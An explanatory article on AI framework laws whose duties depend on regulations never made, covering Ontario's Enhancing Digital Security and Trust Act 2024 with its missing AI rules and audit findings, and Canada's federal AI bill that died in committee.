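# Framework AI laws that are never filled in: cases, causes and legal safeguards

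## How a framework law gets its content

A framework law creates powers and general headings but leaves most of the binding duties to regulations that the government writes later. Critics call an extreme example a skeleton law. Several legislatures have passed framework laws on artificial intelligence that require certain organisations to assess, disclose or control their AI systems, but leave ministers or agencies to decide which organisations and systems are covered and exactly what the organisations must do. These duties bind nobody until the regulations exist, and AI regulations have often been late or incomplete, or have never appeared. Ontario's provisions on AI in the public sector, for example, are in force, but there are no AI regulations under them.

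### From bill to binding duty

The steps have different names in different countries, but their order is much the same. Ontario is a convenient example because its legislature's research staff have set out the steps in detail. A bill passes three readings in the Legislative Assembly, then becomes an Act when the Lieutenant Governor, who represents the King in the province, gives royal assent. Hauerstock and Boyce explain in *When Do Ontario Acts and Regulations Come into Force* that courts then recognise the Act as law and may consider it when they interpret other statutes, but it does not bind the public until it comes into force, which is called commencement.

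An Ontario Act that does not specify when it starts comes into force on the day it receives royal assent. Other Acts set a date, which may be in the past. Many let the government choose the date by proclamation, a formal notice that the Lieutenant Governor issues on the cabinet's advice. The government may proclaim different dates for different sections, and it can withdraw a date that has not yet arrived. In April 2018, for example, it proclaimed that the Smoke-Free Ontario Act, 2017 would come into force on 1 July. It revoked that proclamation on 29 June and brought most of the Act into force in October.

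Regulations are made separately from the Act, on their own timetable. Ontario's government can make them as soon as an Act receives royal assent, so that the whole scheme is ready when the Act comes into force. It can do this quickly when it chooses to. The Provincial Animal Welfare Services Act, 2019 received assent on 5 December 2019 and came into force on 1 January 2020, with five regulations already made. A regulation has no effect until its maker files it with an official registrar. Generally, it is also not effective against a person until the government has published it or the person has actual notice of it.

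The rules may also have an application date, the day from which people must comply, which can be months or years after commencement. Finally, an authority has to enforce them, which takes staff, money and a decision to begin.

### "Prescribed" and "may"

Much of this depends on single words. Here is an invented clause of a common type:

> (1) A prescribed organisation shall publish, in the prescribed form, an account of each artificial intelligence system that it uses.
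>
> (2) The Minister may make regulations prescribing organisations and forms for the purposes of subsection (1).

Suppose a legislature passes this clause and it comes into force the next day. "Prescribed" means specified in a regulation, so a hospital that wants to know whether it must publish anything has to look for a regulation that names hospitals. If no regulation has been made, neither the hospital nor anyone else has to publish anything, even though subsection (1) uses the word "shall". If the Minister makes a regulation that names hospitals but sets no form, the hospital has a duty that it cannot yet perform.

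The word "may" in subsection (2) allows this situation to last. Lord Mustill, one of the judges in the British case *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (1995, All England Law Reports), found that one part of a criminal justice statute always used "may" for a choice and "shall" for an order. He accepted that "may" can mean "shall" where the context demands it, but he did not regard that as the customary usage.

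If subsection (2) used "shall", the Minister would have to make regulations eventually, but without a deadline could keep saying that the work was in progress. Redrafting subsection (1) would change more. If it began "Every organisation, other than one that the regulations exempt, shall publish", and itself specified what the account must contain, the hospital would have a duty from the day the law took effect, and the Minister would have to make a regulation to exempt anyone.

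### Five points at which a law can stay without effect

A law can fail to create binding duties, or create fewer than its text suggests, at five points on the path from bill to enforcement.

1. **The bill dies.** The parliament dissolves or the session ends before the final vote. No statute exists, and the powers to make regulations that the bill contained disappear with it.
2. **The bill passes, but the government does not commence it.** Lord Lloyd, another of the judges in the 1995 case, repeated a lower court's remark that the British statute book is littered with such provisions, and gave the Easter Act 1928 as a good example. The legislature may also repeal an Act that has never been in force, and Ontario does so automatically after about ten years unless the Assembly votes to keep it.
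3. **The Act is in force but has no regulations.** This is an empty statute, and it is easy to overlook. Ontario's official law website shades in grey any section that is not yet in force. A section that is in force and waiting for a missing regulation gets no shading.
4. **The regulations come late or narrow.** A minister may use one enabling provision out of ten, or name a handful of ministries under a law that the legislature debated as one for the whole public sector.
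5. **The rules exist, but someone postpones their application or suspends their enforcement.** Anyone can read the duties, and for the time being nobody has to obey them.

One statute can be at several of these points at once, since governments may commence an Act section by section and write regulations for only some sections. The remedies also differ. Only a new vote can revive a dead bill, but a cabinet can commence an Act quickly. Filling in an empty statute requires officials to draft rules and consult on them, which may take longer than passing the bill did.

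### Reasons for waiting

A legislature may in good faith leave a gap between a law's assent and its commencement. *When Do Ontario Acts and Regulations Come into Force* (Kaye 2011), an earlier edition of the paper by Hauerstock and Boyce, cites reasons listed by Ruth Sullivan, who wrote a leading Canadian book on statutory interpretation. A legislature may want to await some event, give officials time to prepare the administration, or give the public fair warning. Ontario's redrawn electoral map of 2005, for example, took effect only when the legislature next dissolved, in September 2007. Lord Nicholls, who also sat in the 1995 case, described what preparation may involve: drafting regulations, finding staff and accommodation, and writing and printing the literature. He added that the drafting might reveal a serious flaw in the statute.

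The fourth entry on Sullivan's list is to achieve a political goal. Ontario provides an unusual example. In November 2002, the government announced that it would never proclaim certain pension provisions in its own budget bill if the legislature passed them. It promised more consultation and, if necessary, a new bill. The provisions were removed from the bill before third reading, so the promise not to proclaim them was never tested.

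How common is it to leave commencement to the government? Kaye gives a count for Ontario, now a historical one, of the 191 public Acts that the legislature passed from 2006 to 2010:

| How the whole Act was to come into force | Acts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On royal assent | 48 | 25.1% |
| On a fixed date in the past | 14 | 7.3% |
| On a fixed date in the future | 10 | 5.2% |
| By proclamation | 49 | 25.7% |
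| By a mix of methods | 70 | 36.6% |

The government therefore had complete control over the starting date of about a quarter of the Acts. It had some control over many of the mixed Acts, but perhaps not all, because that row also includes Acts that combine assent with a fixed date. The figures include each schedule that contains an Act as a separate Act, and they cover only the method the legislature chose, not how long the government then took or whether it acted at all. Still, they show that delegated commencement was ordinary practice in Ontario, so coming into force by proclamation does not in itself make an AI law unusual.

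### What courts will do about a government that does not act

The leading Canadian authority is a 1970 Supreme Court decision, *Reference re Criminal Law Amendment Act*. (In a reference, a government asks the court for an opinion on a legal question.) Parliament had passed a long statute amending the Criminal Code and other laws, and section 120 allowed the government to bring the Act or "any of the provisions" into force by proclamation. The provisions on drinking and driving required drivers to give a breath sample and entitled them to receive a specimen of their own breath in an approved container. The government brought the compulsory test into force but not the right to a specimen. *The Central Fallacy of Canadian Constitutional Law* (Lyon, 1976) reports the government's explanation that nobody could design and produce a suitable container in time, while provincial attorneys-general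 were pressing for stronger laws against drinking drivers.

A court in British Columbia held the partial proclamation invalid, and one in Alberta followed it. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that the word "provisions" was wide enough to let the government proclaim the Act piece by piece. Justice Laskin added that if the government had failed to meet Parliament's expectations, "the remedy does not lie with the Judges". Justice Martland, for the dissenters, would have required the government to proclaim everything on a given subject or nothing. He pointed to another part of the Act, where one subsection made it an offence to kill an unborn child in the act of birth and the next gave a defence to a person who acted in good faith to save the mother. On the majority's reading, the government could bring the offence into force without the defence, as its own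 lawyer conceded.

Commentators criticized the decision. Lysyk (1971), in *Annual Survey of Canadian Law, Part I, Constitutional Law*, complained that the majority never explained why courts should be so deferential, and saw much force in the view that the government should have to prove that Parliament meant to delegate so sweeping a power. Lyon went further, writing that all nine judges had argued about the meaning of a word and none had asked whether the constitution limits Parliament's power to hand lawmaking to the cabinet. The decision has nonetheless lasted, although Hauerstock and Boyce cite Sullivan's doubt that the Supreme Court would be equally deferential today.

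The government in that case had acted in part, but in 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with a government that had announced it would not act. Since 1964 the state had compensated victims of violent crime under a scheme without a statutory basis, paying what a civil court would have awarded. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 put this scheme into statute, to start on "such day as the Secretary of State may" appoint. No Home Secretary appointed a day. In December 1993 the government declared in a White Paper that the provisions "will not now be implemented". It planned to replace the existing scheme with a cheaper tariff of fixed payments, again without a statute. The Fire Brigades Union and other unions whose members risked violence at work went to court.

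The unions lost on the point that matters most for framework laws, because all five judges refused to order the Home Secretary to commence the scheme. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought that such an order would bring the courts dangerously close to legislating, and that it would be absurd to force a minister to commence provisions that events had since made unsuitable. Lord Mustill worried that a duty to commence would leave every uncommenced provision in every statute open to challenge at any time. In the court below, Sir Thomas Bingham had found a duty to commence the scheme once the minister properly judged it appropriate, but he accepted rising cost as a good reason for delay and so found no breach.

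The unions won, however, on a narrower point, by three votes to two. The majority held that the Home Secretary had to keep commencement under consideration for as long as the provisions remained on the statute book. He could decide against commencement for now, but he could not renounce the power. Nor could he set up a permanent rival scheme that made its future use unrealistic without first asking Parliament to repeal the provisions. Lord Lloyd, in the majority, went furthest, reading the statute as a power to say "when, but not whether". Lord Browne-Wilkinson expressly declined to go that far. Lord Keith, who dissented, accepted a duty to review the matter but thought the minister owed it to Parliament, not to the public.

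The duty to consider is weaker than it may sound. Lord Nicholls found that the Home Secretary had misunderstood it by treating his refusal as final, but saw no point in sending the question back to him because, for financial reasons, the answer would plainly be the same. The government lost because of the White Paper and the new tariff. A minister who announces nothing, introduces no replacement for the statute and reconsiders the question from time to time would be much harder to challenge.

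Judges have occasionally gone further where constitutional rights were at stake. Kaye contrasts two Canadian decisions on whether a court may remedy a breach of the Charter of Rights by treating an unproclaimed provision as law. Manitoba's Court of Appeal declined to do this in 1999, but the British Columbia Supreme Court did it in 2000.

Neither the 1970 nor the 1995 case concerned an Act already in force whose regulations nobody had written. The reasoning probably still applies, since a minister who "may" make regulations has much the same kind of choice as one who "may" appoint a day, and a court that ordered a minister to make rules would also have to consider what they should contain. Lord Browne-Wilkinson observed that when Parliament wants to oblige a minister to commence a law, it sets a time limit, as it did in a 1976 statute on domestic violence. Ontario's legislature instead provided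 for automatic commencement in a 1999 Act on same-sex couples, under which any provisions that the government had not proclaimed by 1 March 2000 came into force on that day.

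## Ontario's public-sector AI law, in force without AI rules

Ontario's legislature set no such date when it passed the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024*, which allows the provincial government to regulate cyber security, the use of AI and the handling of children's digital information in public bodies. All the act's working sections have been in force since January 2025. By early December 2026 the government had made one regulation on cyber security and another on children's information, but none on AI.

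### How the AI sections work

The Act could reach almost the whole public sector. Its definition of a "public sector entity" covers the institutions under Ontario's two freedom of information statutes, such as ministries, provincial agencies, universities, hospitals and municipalities, as well as school boards and children's aid societies. The Legislative Assembly is exempt. The Act also defines the use of AI broadly. It includes systems that a public body buys, develops or has developed for it, as well as publicly available ones, so a city would be using AI if its staff drafted letters with a free chatbot.

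Section 5 contains most of the duties. It applies to "such public sector entities as may be prescribed", and only if they use or intend to use an AI system "in prescribed circumstances". Those entities must:

- inform the public about their use of the system;
- develop and implement an accountability framework for it;
- take prescribed steps to manage its risks;
- meet any prescribed requirements for using it; and
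- avoid any use that the regulations prohibit.

If the government named every hospital in the province but prescribed no circumstances in which section 5 applies, the hospitals would still have no duties under that section.

Section 6, on human oversight, has the same structure. A prescribed body that uses AI in prescribed circumstances must disclose information about the system and ensure that a person oversees its use and provides further information about it. The regulations would have to define what that oversight involves.

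Section 7 lets the cabinet fill in these blanks under eleven headings, some quite specific. For example, the cabinet may specify when a body must update the information it has given the public and what records it must keep of a system's performance. Section 8 lets the responsible minister set technical standards. Both sections use the word "may", and neither has a deadline.

The minister also has fewer powers over AI than over the Act's other subjects. Sections 4 and 11 let the minister issue binding directives on cyber security and on digital technology for children without following the ordinary procedure for regulations. The Act gives no such power for AI in general, so the government can create general AI duties under the Act only by regulation.

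### What a breach would lead to

Even if the government made AI regulations, sections 12 to 14 would leave a person with little to rely on if a city used a prohibited system to refuse them a housing benefit.

Under section 12, nothing in the Act or its regulations creates a private law duty of care. A negligence claim requires such a duty, so the applicant would have to find one elsewhere in the law. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision, so the refusal would stand unless it broke some other law. Under section 14, any other Act or regulation prevails in a conflict, so a regulation on housing benefits that required automated scoring would override an AI regulation that banned it.

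Some of this is defensible. Without section 13, a city that updated its public notice a week late might face challenges to thousands of decisions. But the Act has no fines, inspectors or complaints body to make up for the remedies it withholds. The government would presumably have to rely on its ordinary influence over public bodies, such as its control of their funding.

### From bill to regulations

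The government introduced the bill on 13 May 2024. Its news release, published by Michael Parsa MPP, was headlined *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online* (2024). AI appeared in the line below, which described the bill as "also laying groundwork" for responsible use. The government promised in the release to consult AI experts, the province's privacy commissioner and its human rights commission "as it develops regulations".

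The bill passed third reading and received royal assent on the same day, 25 November 2024, as the law firm Fasken reported in *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent*. On 28 January 2025 the cabinet approved *Order in Council 361/2025*, which brought sections 1 to 16 into force the next day. Under the same order, some of the bill's amendments to the privacy rules for provincial institutions also started on 29 January, but others started on 1 July, which gave institutions five months to prepare. The AI sections needed no such period because they did not yet require anything. Ontario's automatic repeal of old unproclaimed Acts cannot remove these sections, since they are in force.

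Almost fourteen months passed before the first regulations. The government invited public comments on cyber security and children's data through its online Regulatory Registry and its *Digital Ontario* page. The cabinet made both regulations on 12 March 2026, the government filed them on 23 March, and they came into force on 1 July. Two days after the filing, the law firm Hicks Morley told its clients in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that there was still no regulation on AI.

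Later accounts show no change. The government's guide to the Act, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, describes the rules that started in July and lists the same two regulations. The OECD's entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), which an analyst updated in September 2026, still describes powers to make AI rules. On 30 November, two years after assent, the government released an AI Industrial Strategy. *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more for electricity* (Freeman, 2026) reported that the strategy came with a new electricity rate category for data centres. The Canadian Shield Institute, a policy institute, found in *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026) that the government offered frameworks for public trust, some still to come, in place of AI-specific legislation.

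### What the government did regulate

Under the Act, the government also "may" regulate cyber security and children's information, with no deadline. It regulated both, although in each case it named fewer bodies than the Act allowed.

| | Cyber security | Children's information | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies the government may cover | Any public sector entity | School boards and children's aid societies | Any public sector entity |
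| Bodies with duties since 1 July 2026 | Universities, colleges, many hospitals, school boards, children's aid societies | School boards | None |
| Main duties | Run a security programme, assess it, report serious incidents | Give notice before sharing pupils' data with software companies | None |
| Examples of unused powers | Rules for ministries and municipalities | Bans on collecting or sharing certain data | All of them |

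*O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), the cyber security regulation, requires each organisation to appoint a senior manager as its contact with the ministry. The organisation must assess its cyber security within a year and then at least every two years, using industry standards or practices that the ministry's security chief endorses. It must send the ministry a summary, with an overall score, within 30 business days, and report any critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. The regulation sets no minimum score, so a university with very weak security could still comply with the assessment rules.

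The regulation on children's information, *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), is narrower. Before a school board discloses a pupil's personal information to the outside owner or operator of a software application, it must notify the pupil's parent or guardian, or the pupil if aged 16 or 17. The notice must explain what information the board will disclose, to whom, for what purpose and under what legal authority. The regulation does not require consent or prohibit any disclosure. Its definition of a software application covers AI tutors, so a board must give notice before sending pupils' data to the company behind one. This is the closest thing to an AI rule under the Act so far, but it deals with where the data goes and does not require a board to check whether the tutor gives sound answers.

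The government has not explained in its published accounts of the Act why these subjects came first, but there are several plausible reasons. The original announcement led with cyber security and online safety. Much of what was needed for cyber security was also already in place, including established methods of assessment and a central office to receive the reports. School boards did not resist the requirement for security programmes, which the Ontario Public School Boards' Association supported in its submission of 9 February, *Proposed Regulatory Requirements under the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* (2026).

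AI is harder to regulate in one respect, because the government must decide which uses matter. A spelling checker and a system that ranks applicants for social housing might both meet the Act's definition of AI, and few people would want the same rules for both. But a modest regulation, on the scale of the one for school boards, would not need to settle every case. It could require each hospital and municipality to publish a list of the AI systems it uses in decisions about people. The government already publishes such a list for its own ministries, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*.

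Difficulty therefore explains only part of the delay. The government's limited commitment to making rules seems to explain more. On its page *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, it promises further consultation "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector". This commits it to consider AI rules for hospitals, schools and municipalities, but not to make any.

### The "empty shell" criticism

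Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, has been the most persistent critic of the gap. In a May 2025 speech, *Privacy and the AI Regulatory Landscape*, she welcomed the Act's aims but called it "no more than an empty shell". The legislature adopted none of the measures she said her office had recommended including in the bill itself: a risk-based approach, ethical principles, "no-go zones" for AI and independent oversight.

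Eleven months later her director of research and technology, Christopher Parsons, repeated the phrase at a cyber security conference. *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that Parsons said it would remain unclear how the law applied to misuses of AI until the government drafted the regulations. By then the phrase still fitted the Act's AI provisions but not the whole Act, because the government had filed the other two regulations three weeks earlier.

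In her office's annual report, *From Vision to Impact* (2025), the commissioner also objected to the statute's lack of substantive rules and to leaving such important matters for the government "to decide on its own and to oversee itself". An AI regulation would only partly address that objection, because the cabinet could later weaken or revoke it without a vote in the legislature, and no independent body would enforce the regulation under the Act.

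Defenders of framework laws usually argue that technology changes quickly and regulations are easier to amend than statutes. The government drew on this idea in its 2024 release, when it promised to keep working with others as technologies evolved. The argument is a good reason to keep technical standards out of the Act, but a weaker one for leaving out principles such as human oversight of important decisions, which do not depend on the latest model. It does not explain why the regulations should remain unwritten.

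### What applies in the meantime

The government does have AI rules for itself. In its *Consultation* on a Trustworthy AI Framework, part of an open-government plan for 2021–2022, it proposed starting with guidelines for its own use of AI. This eventually led to the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, an internal policy that sets requirements for ministries and provincial agencies. Kosseim dates its publication to early 2025.

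The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Directive works. A ministry that wants to use an AI system completes a workbook that sets out the system's purpose, its risks and how it complies with the Directive. A steering committee of senior officials reviews the proposal and may endorse it, and a council of information technology executives then decides whether to approve it. The Directive requires ministries to assess every system for risks such as bias and security weaknesses, and to use systems trained and tested on representative data. The process is weakest after approval. At the time of the audit, the ministry in charge had not decided who should track approved projects, or how.

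The Directive overlaps with much of what section 5 could require. Kosseim called it a good first step and said its principles drew heavily on her office's recommendations. But the Directive does not bind hospitals, municipalities or school boards. The government's guide to the Act suggests only that organisations "can use these principles" when they write their own policies.

In January 2026 the privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued guidance that does address those bodies. Their *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* are meant to complement the Directive and similar documents elsewhere. The law firm Lerners explains in *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) that the principles cover the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. In Parsons's summary, the commissioners expect AI to be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy,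 transparent and accountable.

Global News, in *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*, described the two watchdogs as "leapfrogging" the government's years of work on an official framework. Teresa Scassa, a law professor who follows Canadian AI policy, wrote that the principles fill a gap left by the province's delay. The principles are only advice, so a school board that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaches a privacy or human rights statute.

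Under those statutes, an organisation without AI duties still has other legal duties. The privacy amendments that accompanied the Act require provincial institutions to assess the privacy impact of certain projects and to report breaches. The commissioner can also apply existing privacy law to AI, and Urosevic reports that the commissioner's office did so in a decision on McMaster University's use of biometric software to supervise exams. However, privacy law covers only systems that handle personal information, and it would not generally require a public body to tell people that it uses AI or to have a person check a system's output.

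### What the Auditor General found

Auditor General Shelley Spence signed her audit on 12 May 2026. Her staff had examined the government's use of AI between January and November 2025. They interviewed officials, tested a selection of AI projects from the previous five fiscal years against the Directive, and compared Ontario's AI strategy with those of other governments. They also reviewed how Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, had chosen AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write notes.

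The auditors found that about 12,000 civil servants visited some 400 AI websites on their work computers from April to August 2025. Microsoft's Defender security software rated 244 of these sites five or lower out of ten, which the auditors classed as unsafe or unsecured. The government had approved only one generative AI site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, and it accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites.

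The ministry offered a voluntary course on responsible AI use, which 1,800 of 55,000 staff (3%) had completed by August 2025. The ministry could see which sites its staff visited but did not monitor whether they uploaded personal information there, so it could not rule out a leak, though none of this proves that one occurred.

The audit also examined the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to check people's identity before they use government services online. The vendor had tested one version on 214 people, a group its own report described as too small. A later test covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The Directive required representative testing, but the ministry had not challenged these results. At the time of the audit, it had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch. The risk was that the system would wrongly reject people from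 some groups more often than others.

The findings on AI scribes were the most striking. Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated conversations, and medical professionals checked the notes that the systems produced. All 20 of the vendors that it went on to approve had made errors:

- nine systems invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned;
- twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed; and
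- seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation.

These vendors could still win approval because of how Supply Ontario scored the bids. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points out of 530, about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. No single criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 407 points, above the pass mark of 371. Eleven of the approved vendors had submitted no outside audit report or certificate of their security.

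The test used only two conversations, too few to establish how often a scribe makes mistakes in ordinary use, and doctors are supposed to review the notes. But the test may have made the systems look better than they are, because the vendors produced the notes away from the evaluators and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

### Which failings a regulation would have addressed

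Most of the failings inside the government did not result from the missing AI regulation. The ministry could have blocked unsafe websites or made its course compulsory without any new law, and it told the auditors that it had since blocked high-risk sites. The facial recognition system is an even clearer case, because the Directive already required representative testing and the ministry did not challenge test results that fell short of it. A regulation with the same wording would have made this internal requirement a legal one. But the Act has no penalties and leaves the resulting decisions valid, so it is doubtful that this alone would have changed the ministry's behaviour.

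The Act allows the government to prohibit AI uses, but the auditors noted that the ministry had not identified any to ban. The government could ban a use in ministries through the Directive, while a regulation under the Act could extend the ban to hospitals, municipalities and schools.

Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to check the medical notes an AI scribe wrote, but they did not have to confirm in the system that they had done so. Section 6 would let the government require human oversight in hospitals, and section 8 would let the minister set an accuracy standard for the scribes hospitals use. At present, hospitals do not have to choose a scribe from Supply Ontario's list.

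Even a good regulation would not have covered family doctors in independent practice, who also use scribes but are not public sector entities under the Act. A duty on hospitals would not have corrected Supply Ontario's scoring either. The Directive applies to provincial agencies that use AI, whereas Supply Ontario was choosing products for others to use. The Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario follow the Directive's principles in future purchases. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and ask for bias test results, but it rejected her recommendation to give more weight to security, bias and accuracy.

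It can be hard to say what a rule would have prevented. In September 2024, for example, an AI transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at an Ontario hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A former staff member had used the tool without approval. A regulation might have made the hospital look for such tools sooner, but a simple ban on unapproved tools would have added little, because this one was already unapproved.

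The audit provides much less evidence about the organisations for which the missing regulation matters most. Municipalities are increasingly adopting AI tools, but the audit did not cover them, as AMCTO, an association of Ontario municipal officials, pointed out in *AI in the Public Sector*. The Directive does not apply to them either, and the 2024 privacy amendments applied only to provincial institutions. A resident may therefore have to file a freedom of information request to find out which AI systems a city uses and for what.

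## Canada's federal AI bill, which died before its rules were written

On 16 June 2022, Canada's federal government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated private-sector AI across the country. AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, alongside a new privacy law for businesses and a tribunal to hear appeals under that law. AIDA left the meaning of its central term, "high-impact system", to regulations. Parliament never passed the bill, so the government never made those regulations.

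### What the bill settled and what it left open

AIDA covered anyone who designed, developed, offered or managed an AI system in international or interprovincial trade, but exempted federal government institutions. Most of its duties concerned high-impact systems, and *Bill C-27* (2022) defined such a system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations".

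| Subject | What the bill fixed | What it left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Those responsible for an AI system must assess whether it is high-impact | The criteria, and how to assess |
| Risk | They must identify, reduce and monitor risks of harm or biased output from a high-impact system | The measures required, and when unequal treatment is justified |
| Publication | They must describe the system online in plain language, including its uses and safeguards | When and how, and any further contents |
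| Notification | They must tell the minister if the system causes, or is likely to cause, material harm | The meaning of "material harm", and the form of the notice |
| Administrative penalties | The government may create a scheme | Which breaches count, the amounts, the procedure and any appeals |
| Criminal offences | Three offences, with their penalties | Nothing |

If Parliament had passed AIDA and the cabinet had brought all of it into force without making any regulations, a bank that used AI to score loan applicants would have had to assess whether its system was high-impact without any criteria for doing so. No system could have met the definition, so the bank would have had nothing to mitigate, publish or report. The minister could not have ordered the bank to stop using a dangerous system, because that power also covered only high-impact systems. The Act's fines for breaking these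 duties, of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, would have applied to almost nothing. One possible exception was a duty to manage anonymised data, which did not depend on the definition. But businesses had to perform it "in accordance with the regulations", and without any, lawyers could have argued about what it required.

AIDA's three criminal offences would have applied from the first day. The first was building or using an AI system with personal information known or believed to come from a crime. The second was knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. The third was releasing a system to defraud the public. An individual could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. AIDA therefore set out more in the statute itself than the AI sections of Ontario's Act did.

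Under sections 36 and 37, the cabinet and the minister would have had the power to make regulations ("may"), but no duty or deadline to do so. The cabinet would also have chosen the "day or days" on which AIDA came into force, so it could have brought the offences into force and left the rest for later.

The minister would also have been in charge of enforcement. Section 33 would have let him designate a senior official of his own department as the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and delegate to that official any power except making regulations. By default, the commissioner would have policed AI companies while working for the Minister of Industry, who was responsible for helping them grow.

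### A two-year timetable for the rules

The government tried to explain what the regulations might look like in a companion document, which it released on 13 March 2023. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented AIDA's framework as a first step towards a new regulatory system. It also gave a timetable for the first regulations, which the law firm McMillan summarised for its clients:

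1. six months of consultation on what the regulations should contain;
2. twelve months to draft them;
3. three months of consultation on the drafts; and
4. three months before they came into force.

McMillan calculated that AIDA's provisions would not come into force until two years after the bill received royal assent, or 2025 at the earliest.

The government planned to bring AIDA and its first regulations into force together, which would have prevented the situation Ontario is in. But if drafting of the regulations had stalled, AIDA could have remained out of force. The 24-month timetable was only a statement of intent, and the bill set no consequence for missing it. The 2025 date also depended on Parliament passing the bill within months. If the bill had passed at the end of 2024, the 24 months would have run to the end of 2026.

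### The objection that AIDA was a shell

Members of Parliament noticed the gap early. In a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, the Green Party's Elizabeth May asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" She also complained of "a great deal of tautology" in the AI part and quoted the definition of a high-impact system as her example.

Business lawyers had the same difficulty. Dentons told its clients that AIDA "lacks substance" because it left so much of its essential content to future regulations. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, wrote that politicians and the public worried that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". The government had meant its companion document to calm that worry, but in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, Sookman (2023) called it an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms.

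Businesses and supporters of strong regulation both objected to the sentence in section 5 that left cabinet to define "high-impact" later. The bill contained few definite duties, but it already set the maximum fines, and companies could not tell which of their products might expose them to those fines. Hemmadi (2023), in *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules*, reported that founders of AI start-ups were concerned about the lack of detail for this reason, among others. Supporters of strong regulation worried that a later cabinet could define "high-impact" so narrowly that it covered hardly anything.

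Teresa Scassa and Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher on AI governance, both criticised the government for holding no public consultation on AIDA before it tabled the bill. The government planned to consult after assent, when it started work on the regulations. By then, members of Parliament would have voted without knowing whether the Act would cover a few medical and hiring systems or much of the software industry. Respondents could have influenced the cabinet's choices about the regulations, but not the Act itself.

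### The case for flexibility, and what the amendments did to it

The government had two main reasons for leaving so much open. The preamble to Bill C-27 called for an "agile regulatory framework" that would help organisations comply and innovate. It also called for AI systems to be consistent with national and international standards. In 2022 the European Union was still negotiating its own AI law. If Canada had fixed its categories first, companies that sold in both markets might have had to classify their products under two incompatible schemes.

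The first argument gained some force when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the government tabled the bill. If Parliament had settled a list of high-impact uses that June, it might well have left out general-purpose chatbots.

But when the government decided to deal with these systems, it did so by amending the bill. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, described his proposed changes to the House of Commons industry committee in October 2023 and sent it the full text on 28 November. In his covering letter the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped them under five headings:

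- high-impact systems;
- international alignment;
- the duties of different businesses along the AI supply chain;
- general-purpose systems; and
- a clearer and stronger role for the commissioner.

The first heading addressed the main complaint. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, shows that the government proposed deleting the reference to criteria in regulations. A system would instead be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the Act. The schedule had seven classes, including decisions about employment, decisions about who receives a service, some uses of biometric data, and content moderation on online platforms. The bank in the earlier example could have seen from the schedule that its loan-scoring system was probably covered.

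These amendments weaken the claim that the definition had to wait for regulations, because the government had written down the most important categories seventeen months after tabling the bill, with no Act in force. The list could also have been both definite and flexible, since Parliament can put a list in a schedule and let the cabinet add to it. The need for compatibility with other countries is a better argument for waiting, but it applies mainly to technical definitions and standards. Parliament could still have said in 2022 that automated hiring decisions were high-impact.

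The changes never took effect. The committee had to adopt them before they could become part of the bill, and the bill never left the committee.

### How the bill ended

Bill C-27 took ten months to pass second reading, the stage at which the House of Commons approves a bill in principle. The House referred it to the industry committee in April 2023 (Fasken, *Bill C-27*, 2023), and it was still there at the start of 2025.

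On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader. The Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice the same day. This ended the session, so Bill C-27 died.

The House could have agreed to revive the bill in a new session at the stage it had reached. But Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March, called an election before Parliament sat again, and after an election a government has to introduce its bills again from the start.

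### Whether emptiness killed it

The missing content made AIDA unpopular, but it is a poor explanation for the death of Bill C-27. Prorogation in January 2025 ended unfinished government bills whatever they contained. The privacy law in the first part of Bill C-27 died that day too, although it had 130 sections and most of its duties were in the text. So did a separate online-safety bill, C-63. An earlier attempt at the same privacy reform, Bill C-11 of 2020, had no AI part, and it died when the government called an election in 2021. Prorogation does not explain why Bill C-27 was still unfinished after two and a half years.

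Bundling AIDA with the privacy law and the tribunal was probably one reason. May agreed with another member who had objected that C-27 was "three bills in one". Committees normally consider a bill's clauses in order, and AIDA came last, so any dispute over the other two parts would have delayed it. AIDA could also delay the privacy law, because hearings on AI took up committee time.

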